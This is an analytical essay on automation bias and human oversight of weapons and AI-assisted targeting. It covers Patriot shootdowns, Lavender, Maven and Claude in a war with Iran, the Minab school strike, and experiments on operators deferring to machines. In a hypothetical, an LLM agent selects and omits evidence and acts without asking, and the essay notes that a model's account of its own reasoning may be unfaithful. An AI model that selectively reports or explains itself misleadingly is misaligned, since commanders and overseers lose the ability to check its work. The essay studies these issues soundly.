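- Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but this war involved nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights.

The board's figures show the same arithmetic as the example of launchers and milk tankers. Two friendly aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But US Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the war, so friendly aircraft accounted for 18% of them. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even rare mistakes made up a large share of the attacks.

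The Army's air-defence commander, Major General Michael Vane, initially saw the problem as one of operator vigilance. He described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and asked Hawley's laboratory for help. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) put much less of the blame on the operators. He traced the deaths to "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated what they could and left the rest to the crew, without working out what that involved or whether people could do it.

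The US Army came to rely on the Patriot air defence system's automatic mode gradually. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where misidentification was much less likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles during the 1991 Gulf War because some steps in intercepting a ballistic missile happen too fast for a person to take part. The apparent success made the Army complacent. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but the developers never fully fixed this, and the warnings did not reach the people training operators. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key posts. An Army board of inquiry concluded that crews with so little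 training should not be operating such a deadly system.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had a stake in this explanation. But the British inquiry independently criticised Patriot training for teaching crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley calls the result automation bias, but that diagnosis needs support from experiments as well as from the two accidents.

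Both Hawley and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That would probably have saved the F/A-18, because in semi-automatic mode the order to bring launchers to ready would not have fired anything. It's less clear that it would have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did decide to launch. They needed better information or permission to wait, since another crew with the same symbol, the same silent transponder and the same minute to decide might also have launched.

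### A launcher that pointed the wrong way

Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq. Iranian air defences were expecting retaliation. A Revolutionary Guards mobile launcher fired two missiles at the aircraft, killing all 176 people on board.

According to Iran's Civil Aviation Organization, the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north, so the directions on its display were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be coming from somewhere else, and the operator took it for a hostile missile. He tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the approval his orders required. A Revolutionary Guards commander said the operator had about ten seconds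 to decide.

The missiles reached the aircraft that the operator had chosen despite the misalignment, because the launcher used the same wrong direction for north to measure the target's position and to guide the missiles. But the misalignment meant that the aircraft did not appear to have just left the city's main airport, which would have been an obvious clue that it was an airliner.

The rules also required the operator to hold fire if he could not reach his commanders, so the radio failure should have prevented the attack. He ignored the rule, presumably because he thought people would die if he waited. A radio failure is much less dangerous if the launcher physically cannot fire without approval, though such a lock would also stop it from firing at a real missile while the radio was down.

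The misalignment is plausible, but this account is weaker than the American and British ones because Iran was investigating its own armed forces and outsiders could not check the launcher's data. In 2021, a Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but complained that Iran had supplied little evidence for its explanation.

### A cruiser fires on its own side's jets

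On the night of 21 December 2024, GMT, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The *Gettysburg* carries Aegis, like the *Vincennes*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's 152-page investigation.

The crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly" and believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Investigators found that the crew misidentified a jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, the kind the Houthis in Yemen had been firing at US ships for months. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had been failing for weeks, and the carrier's strike group had done almost nothing about it. Yet the investigators found that people relied on the "expectation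 and false belief" that both were working.

That belief made a missing reply seem more informative than it was. Neither crew knew of the fault in the Tornado's case, but here the strike group had repeatedly recorded the fault and could have told its ships to discount the missing replies.

The airmen in the first jet watched the launch and at first thought the missile was meant for a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected, moments before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could have ordered the ship to break off or cease fire, gave no such order for almost five minutes.

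Even a prompt order would probably have come too late for the first jet, and perhaps for the second, because both launches took place between 11:25 and 11:26 pm and the five-minute delay began at 11:25. The delay mattered more for a third F/A-18, which the crew had also targeted but did not fire on.

The *Gettysburg* belonged to the carrier's strike group, but the two ships had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart. On the night of the shootdown, the cruiser's captain was surprised to learn that commanders had reassigned jets from a strike mission to air defence, and he telephoned his superiors to object. The Navy's summary, reproduced by SeaWaves, cites a lack of integrated training opportunities. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that officials called the shootdown preventable. The Navy relieved the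 captain of command in January 2025, but it has redacted many of the investigation's conclusions, including those on accountability.

The computer's track was accurate aboard the *Vincennes* in 1988, so the crew would have seen their mistake if they had glanced at the right screen. Telling crews to trust their displays more would have helped there. It would not have helped aboard the *Gettysburg* in 2024, where the displays contributed to the error and someone needed to know which ones had stopped being reliable.

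### The officer who did not believe the warning

On 1 September 1983 Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, killing 269 people. Three weeks later the Soviet Union was on alert for American retaliation. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that just after midnight on 26 September, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more.

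Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer who had to pass the warning up the chain of command, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, that the Oko satellite system was new, and that Soviet ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

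Petrov overrode a report from Oko, a warning system that could not launch anything. Even if he had confirmed the warning, Soviet leaders would still have had to decide whether to respond. We remember him partly because he guessed correctly. He later admitted that he had not been certain, and an officer who dismissed a real attack for similar reasons would have been making the same gamble.

Still, the differences between his situation and the Patriot crew's explain more than his temperament does. He knew what a real attack should look like, while the Patriot crew had been trained on generic threats and not on how to spot false alarms. He could check the satellites against a separate set of radars. He could also wait a few minutes without expecting a missile to hit his own post, while the Patriot crew thought they were the target.

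### Has a weapon attacked with no human in control?

In March 2021 a United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and loitering munitions against retreating troops and convoys in 2020. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, as an example of an autonomous weapon, and said that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Many news stories treated this as the first time a machine had killed someone without a human making the decision.

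The panel's findings are good evidence that someone sent the Kargu-2 to Libya, and some evidence of what it could do. But the panel did not identify a particular strike in which the drone chose its target, or report that anyone died in one. The Kargu-2 can also work under an operator's control, and the wreckage of a truck could be identical whether an operator picked it on a video feed or the drone picked it by itself.

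Ukrainian intelligence's 2025 claim that Russia's V2U drone is autonomous has the same gap. Captured drones can reveal a camera, a processor and recognition software, which would show that the weapon could choose a target but not that it did so in a particular attack. Ukraine also has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, though that alone doesn't make the description false. In the other prominent case from 2025, the Spiderweb raid on Russian airfields, operators chose the final targets, so the raid is evidence of software completing attacks on targets that humans had chosen.

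A lost radio signal does not prove that a weapon acted autonomously, because the operator may have selected the target before the link failed. Proof would require a mission file showing that nobody had designated the target in advance and a flight log showing that nobody intervened between activation and impact. The side that launched the weapon normally holds both and has little reason to publish them. No such records are public for the Kargu-2 or the V2U.

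The 2003 Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18 is still the best-documented attack that nobody decided to make. People supervised the system throughout, and one of them gave the order that led to the launch, but he did not intend to fire.

| Case | What the equipment showed | What people believed | Time to decide | Who could have stopped it | Where the errors arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft, plus a military IFF code probably sent by another | An F-14 was descending to attack | 3 min 40 s, mostly spent on other threats | The captain, his air-defence adviser or the regional commander; the captain of the *Sides* could have spoken up | Between the two (IFF code); human (reports of a descent, though a reused track number may have contributed) |
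| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile with no IFF reply | The same | About 1 min | The battery crew, by waiting | Machine (faulty transponder, broad criteria); between the two (training to trust the system) |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | The order would only prepare the launchers | Unclear | The tactical director, by veto or abort | Machine (false track); between the two ("ready" meant "fire") |
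| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | An aircraft in the wrong direction | A hostile missile was approaching | About 10 s, by Iran's account | The operator | Human (alignment, firing without approval); between the two (misleading display) |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Unknown aircraft, with unreliable IFF and data link | An anti-ship missile was approaching and all friendly jets had landed | Unclear | The ship's captain; the battle watch captain | Machine (IFF, Link 16); human (false belief that both worked, slow cease-fire) |
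| Petrov, 1983 | Five missile launches | It was a false alarm | Minutes | Petrov, who rejected the warning | Machine, corrected by a human |
| Kargu-2, 2020, and V2U, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No autonomous attack established |

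## What goes wrong when software lists targets for human approval?

In most of the shootdowns, someone had minutes or less to judge an object that was already on a screen. A decision-support system can start searching stored intelligence for targets, both people and buildings, days before an attack, so in principle the person who approves its list has more time to veto a target than a Patriot crew does. But the list may have thousands of entries, and the reviewer may see only the evidence that the software or an old database supplied.

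### From scattered records to a ranked list

Suppose an army is looking for the members of a rocket unit. The software first gathers records, such as satellite images, sensor readings and phone data. It then links the records that seem to concern the same person, which can go wrong if two brothers share a phone. Next it scores how closely each person matches known members of the unit and ranks people by score. Officers consider only those whose scores meet a threshold. To order a strike on any of them, a commander also needs the person's location and a suitable weapon.

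Well before the final approval, people choose the data sources and the examples of known members, and they set the threshold. These choices largely determine what it means for a name to be on the list. Villar points out in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* that older software followed rules written by people, while newer systems derive their own rules from training data. A newer system may therefore count frequent phone changes against someone without anyone having decided that it should.

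A high score shows only that a person resembles members of the unit. Under IHL, attackers may target civilians only while those civilians are taking part in the fighting. Villar argues that this judgement depends on the circumstances at the time, which a profile built from correlated data leaves out, and concludes that approving such profiles is not a real legal assessment. That conclusion is fair for a reviewer who has neither the time nor the access to check the drone footage behind a profile, but it is too strong as a general rule because a reviewer with enough of both can do so.

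### Lavender and the Gospel

Much of the public debate about such lists concerns Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, described software of that name that the Israeli army used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad for assassination. According to the summary in Fortune (2024), the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics of a militant they matched. Its training data included some civil defence workers, so it may have learned to treat signs of rescue work as signs of militancy.

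Lavender's list reportedly had up to 37,000 names at one point. Intelligence officers told Abraham that the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's identifications were wrong, but still gave sweeping approval to use its lists early in the war. Officers did not have to check why the software had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source, quoted by Longreads (2024), spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that the person was male, and called the human role a "rubber stamp". Abraham also reported that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in a strike on a senior commander.

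Other software, called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), listed buildings to bomb. According to The Conversation, a system called Where's Daddy? followed people on Lavender's list and alerted the army when they went home, often to their families. A strike could therefore kill a militant's children or, if the man had been wrongly identified, a family with no militant in it.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the 10% error rate means that one listed person in ten was not a militant, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. As with the launchers and milk tankers, an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. Checking that a target is male would catch almost none of these errors, because it removes only women and every man listed by mistake would pass.

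The Israeli military replied that the software's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It also described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people cleared for attack. This reply only partly contradicts the officers' account, because humans could make every decision while spending only 20 seconds on each.

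Some of the account has support beyond Abraham's sources. The military has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, and Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that it did not deny Lavender's existence. In December 2024, the New York Times separately supported the claim about civilian deaths, reporting that an Israeli order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The error rate and review times are less certain because they come from unnamed officers whose claims Fortune could not verify, and one officer's 20-second reviews may not be typical. The army's logs could show how long reviewers spent on each name and how many they rejected.

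### Maven in the war on Iran

The main American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described it. He said Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies which friendly unit is best placed to strike a target, then generates plans that include the direction of attack and the munitions. Because Stanley was speaking at Palantir's own conference, his talk is better evidence of what Maven is for than of how well it works.

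The US military had already acknowledged using Maven for particular strikes. In early 2024, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven's image recognition had helped identify targets the US had just bombed. Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, calls this the military's first such public statement.

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was far larger. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, the Washington Post reported that Maven was generating and prioritising targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff get through vast amounts of information, while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

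It is harder to establish what language models did. Maven works with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, describes a larger role, ranking targets, and The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These accounts may loosely describe the same process, since a point of interest can become a target once an analyst adds it to a list, or they may actually disagree. The reports establish that Claude was part of the targeting software used in Iran, but they do not connect its output to any particular strike.

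### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026) records at least 157 deaths, and Just Security reports at least 165. A preliminary US inquiry found in March that American forces were probably responsible, though the government had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September.

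The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guards naval base. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school later had a playground, bright paint and its own entrance. It also had a website, which The Business Standard describes in *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's label still dated from when the building was part of the base.

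At least one American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them as early as 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Intelligence staff, image specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders later reviewed the target, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. These reviews gave less protection than their number suggests, because they all relied on the same mistaken record. For example, a lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility will consider whether striking a naval facility is lawful, but may not check whether the record is correct.

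Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that several other decisions had made the error harder to catch. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before it, so staff had to assess more than 1,000 possible targets within days. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. ProPublica reports that the command refilled a few of the posts for the Iran campaign, but Bloomberg's sources said nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site.

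The same officials blamed overreliance on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts could both be true. If staff skipped a check because they thought Maven was doing it, their reliance on the software would have contributed to the strike even though the software worked as designed.

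CNN's reporting points to a different failure. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the alerts covered only the age of a record and staff expected Maven to detect contradictions within it, but the published reporting doesn't settle this.

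Reports differ on whether AI picked the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) states that Bloomberg reported Maven had recommended the site. The New Indian Express, whose account of Bloomberg's findings is much fuller, says only that the old classification entered the targeting system, where Maven helped combine information and prioritise targets. It adds that nothing reported so far shows AI choosing the school by itself. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, but that is his opinion and not a finding of the inquiry.

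Strong evidence points to an outdated record as the main cause, while the role of AI is still an allegation. The evidence for overreliance is thinner than the number of articles suggests, because the Los Angeles Times, the New Indian Express and the Hindustan Times all draw on officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Pentagon's report could settle the matter by showing who or what put the school on the list, which alerts appeared and who dismissed them. In October 2026, officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

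Lawfare argues that the real problem is a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, with or without AI. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 gives this some support, since planners had placed a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address and their databases failed to reveal the mistake. But in Iran, the process and the software are hard to separate. ARI cites reports that AI-assisted targeting allowed a pace of strikes that people alone could not have sustained. If those reports are right, AI may have contributed to the error at Minab by making it possible to prepare so many targets so quickly, even if it was never used on the school's record.

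### When software chooses the evidence

The reviewers at Minab at least had a record that someone could have compared with a recent photograph. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that agents built on language models will make such errors harder to find. Such an agent combines a language model with a memory, access to other tools, and software that lets it plan and act without a rule for every situation.

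Suppose a commander tells a software agent to look for rocket launchers near a village. The agent divides the job into smaller tasks and decides which drone to send where, without asking anyone. It interprets a garbled radio transcript and a blurred image as signs of the same launcher. It discounts one informant because it has stored a note that his last report was wrong. It then reports to the commander, in a short summary, that a launcher is probably in a barn. Even if the informant had said that a farmer keeps a milk tanker there, the commander would not learn this from the summary.

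Davidovic compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect in good faith, but the wrongful charge results more from the officer's selection than from the prosecutor's decision. Davidovic argues that the important judgements in an attack likewise come when the agent chooses and interprets the evidence, before the approver sees anything.

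Davidovic takes seriously the point that a human still makes the final decision, but she doubts that this amounts to independent judgement if the agent has determined which target to present and what to say about it. She also doesn't think it is enough that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. An agent changes its priorities and draws on its memory during a mission, so neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's fully explain a given result. She rejects live supervision too, because no person can follow an agent through thousands of data streams. Supervisors would need another AI system to do it, and would then have to trust that system.

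The argument is strongest on omissions. A reviewer can check the picture when image software mistakes a tanker for a launcher, but has nothing to check when an agent leaves out a report. Human staff also decide what a commander sees, though, and the Minab reviewers never saw the 2019 note even though no published account suggests that a language model left it out. Who selects the evidence matters less than whether the approver can find out what is missing. A commander can ask an analyst what she left out, but a language model asked the same question may give a plausible answer that does not reflect how it produced the summary. However, an agent can keep a complete log of the files it opened, which few analysts do.

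Davidovic also draws too sharp a line between agents and older tools, which she describes as deterministic systems where a human decides in advance what to flag. As Villar notes, systems trained on data already derive their own rules. Davidovic's argument is mostly about future systems. She mentions Lattice, Anduril's battle-management software, but says there is no reason to think it is a language-model agent. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, however, calls for agents at every stage from campaign planning to the attack.

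She thinks her argument leads logically to a ban, but considers one unrealistic because companies already sell these systems. Instead, she wants armies to stop treating nominal approval as a safeguard. She says they should test agents together with their users, build in technical checks that don't rely on a language model's interpretation, and state exactly what the human still involved is judging. Her argument is conceptual, and it would take experiments to establish how well people catch errors in a machine's output.

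### The case for using these systems

A modern command receives more data than its staff can read. If software doesn't sort it, people have to ignore most of it, possibly including the report that a building is now a school. Speed can save lives too, because a mobile launcher may fire again or move into a town while analysts are still checking it. Semafor reports that Maven cuts planning from hours or days to minutes by letting staff plan a strike in a single program. Using one program should also reduce clerical errors, because each time someone copies coordinates from one program to another, they may swap two digits and send a missile to the wrong street. None of these sources measures that reduction.

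Better software might have caught the error at Minab. A program that searched every intelligence system could have found the analyst's 2019 note, and one that compared old and new satellite images could have flagged the wall. An ordinary web search might have found the school's website. One of Bloomberg's sources said Palantir has since built tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would rule it out. These tools are useful only if they can search the systems that hold those facts and if officers act on the warnings. They could also make reviewers less careful if reviewers treat the lack of a warning as proof that a target is valid.

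How much this software benefits civilians depends on how commanders use the time it saves. If it halves the work needed to prepare a target, the same staff can check each target twice as thoroughly or prepare twice as many. On the first day in Iran, commanders prioritized preparing more targets.

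## How often do people catch the machine's mistake?

A person who approves a list of targets, or watches a weapon that fires by itself, can prevent a wrong strike only by noticing the error and acting on it. Researchers have studied how often people do this since the 1990s, but mostly with students, pilots and doctors. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and report what they call the first direct experimental evidence from a military group.

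The cadets had a few seconds to decide from the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. Like the cadets, these people were in their late teens or twenties and had been to university.

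When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of rounds and the public in about 18%. These figures cover the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft against a guide, and they adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The cadets didn't necessarily catch the other 92% of errors, because some had already given the same wrong answer before they saw the advice.

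West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this training helped. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public but less inclined to think it more accurate than humans. They were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice rounds. The public managed 52%, about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing lose little by taking advice. The cadets still resisted bad advice better after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were far more common, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. The study is good evidence that these cadets resisted bad advice better than the public, but weaker evidence that training was the reason.

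### Who follows the advice?

The public sample came from a larger experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft test to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer in 20% of rounds with AI advice. The figure rose to 25% for people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

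The curve measures how often people changed their answers, whether the advice was good or bad, so it shows reliance on AI and not necessarily mistakes. The low figure at the expert end is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 got full marks on both questions about AI. The share of changes that corrected an error rather than introduced one is more informative about mistakes. Among people who had done poorly in practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

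Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its own answer, which randomly contradicted theirs half the time. Participants, who had been reminded that mistakes could kill children, answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

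When a robot contradicted them, 135 people at a university reversed their identifications 58% of the time. In an online version with 423 people, the figure was 67%. In the university experiment, accuracy fell from 72% before the robot's advice to 54% after a contradiction, and online it fell from 65% to 41%. People still reversed their identifications 65% of the time when a machine only displayed its answer in a text box, so the robot's humanlike manner made little difference.

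These figures differ from the cadets' 8% partly because the studies counted differently. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the advice contradicted the participant, while Kahn and colleagues counted every easy round with wrong advice. Another difference, which matters for targeting, is that the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to compare with the robot's answer. The reviewers at Minab had only an outdated record to go on, so their situation was closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

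Holbrook and colleagues call the behaviour overtrust, partly because the robot had introduced itself as fallible and then disagreed so often. But deferring was somewhat reasonable, because nobody told the participants whether their answers were right, and frequent disagreement could equally have meant that their own memories were bad. On average they were only about 55% confident in their first answers. The experiment shows how readily people defer to an adviser of unknown quality, but not whether they would keep deferring after watching it fail.

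### Missed warnings and false alarms

Research on automation bias began in aviation. The classic experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better.

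The students could make omission errors, failing to act because the machine gave no warning, or commission errors, acting on a wrong recommendation. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report from the same line of research, compared identical events with and without an aid. It found that the aid, rather than general carelessness, caused the omission errors, and that the aid modestly improved performance when it worked.

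Medical studies show the same mixture of help and harm. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a test in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs with software that flagged possible mistakes. Correct alerts reduced missed prescribing errors by 38% to 47%, depending on the difficulty of the case and whether anyone interrupted the student. When the software was wrong, missed errors rose by 25% to 33%, and students accepted more than half of its false alarms.

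Experience helps people catch the machine's mistakes, but even very experienced people miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

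A reviewer can miss the machine's mistake by not looking at the evidence, by explaining away what contradicts the machine, or by looking at the evidence without taking it in. The reviewer may then misremember the evidence, which hides the lapse. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots in a simulator and found that they tended to "remember" expected signals that had never appeared. An investigator who only interviews the crew after a wrong strike may therefore hear about confirming evidence that nobody saw.

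A machine's ranking can also steer attention before anyone makes a decision. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled lists of possible matches from a fingerprint database. Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. Officers working through a ranked list of targets may do the same with the top names, and they would then look harder for signs that an innocent man with a high score is a target.

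People become worse at catching a machine's mistakes when they watch a reliable system for hours with nothing to correct, because their attention drifts. Short experiments can't measure this effect well, and the typical cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes.

Over months of relying on a machine, people can also lose the skill they need to disagree with it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which clinicians were about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided three months after AI support was introduced. An air-defence operator who no longer practises identifying aircraft would likewise be less able to judge whether the computer was right. One clinical study can't show how fast that would happen, but it is a reason for operators to keep practising without the machine.

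### Why a better machine is harder to correct

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, and an analyst judges each one separately. She is right 90% of the time, whether or not the target is valid.

| | Software right 80% of the time | Software right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong targets proposed | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong targets she objects to | 180 | 9 |
| Valid targets she objects to | 80 | 99 |
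| Share of her objections that are justified | 69% | 8% |

With the better software, typically eleven of every twelve objections she makes are mistaken. She therefore has good reason to doubt her next objection, and so does a commander who has lost valid targets to her earlier ones. But if she responds by approving everything, she catches no errors, even though she could have spotted nine out of ten. Sound reasoning, as well as laziness or fear of a superior, can therefore discourage people from contradicting a system that is usually right.

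The better software is still safer in this example. If she approves every target it proposes, 10 wrong ones get through, compared with 20 if she uses the worse software and acts on every objection. Acting on every objection to the better software would reduce the 10 to 1, but it would also mean refusing or delaying 99 valid targets. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, as with a detection threshold. The example also assumes that she and the software make unrelated mistakes. If the same blurred image fools both, she will catch fewer errors.

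In experiments, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. In Dratsch's study, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility before the errors began. An army that introduces new software with a run of successful demonstrations may be building the same trust in its operators.

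### When people reject good advice

People also reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion when the advice comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct advice 44% of the time and the public 45%. They conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice.

That conclusion is doubtful. The number of trials analysed is about what all the easy rounds with AI advice would produce, including those where the advice agreed with the first answer. If those rounds were included, the 44% includes many cadets who were already right and had nothing to change. The paper also acknowledges that people may have kept their answers out of self-confidence rather than distrust of the machine.

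*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) reports an experiment in which an aid recommended steering left or right. People followed it 75% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much.

Distrust also depends on the kind of question. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, participants often questioned the robot's right to advise them. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." The same person might well accept a computer's opinion on a technical question, such as the shape of a wing.

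Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, so the crew of the *Vincennes* had no correct identification to reject. Kahn and colleagues say Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, and mistakenly offer the case as a deadly example of aversion. Petrov's case is not an example either, because the warning he rejected was false.

The danger to civilians when a person rejects a correct judgement by the machine depends on what the machine identified. If it was a launcher, the launcher is spared, at least for now, but if it was a milk tanker, the driver may be killed. Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that a picture showed civilians than one that it showed enemies. This gives civilians some protection, but participants still reversed many judgements of both kinds.

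### Do the proposed remedies work?

Warning people that the machine makes mistakes seems to do little while they are using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, with help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type. On that type, people made errors 32% of the time with a warning, 35% without one, and 4% without any AI help. The gap between the warned and unwarned groups was wider in a later phase, when their error rates were 15% and 24%. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a similar experiment in which people with AI help got an average of 2.2 of ten misleading samples wrong, compared with 0.7 for people working alone.

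Training with known failures goes further, because operators have to notice the machine's failures themselves. Bengio and colleagues describe "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff depend too much on an AI system, and cite research showing that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that people distrust a system more after it fails, even if it is normally reliable. Such training can therefore probably change behaviour, but it could also teach operators to reject good advice. A useful drill would mix correct and incorrect targets, and count both the incorrect targets operators accept and the correct ones they reject. The cadets' results are encouraging, but that study did not test this kind of training.

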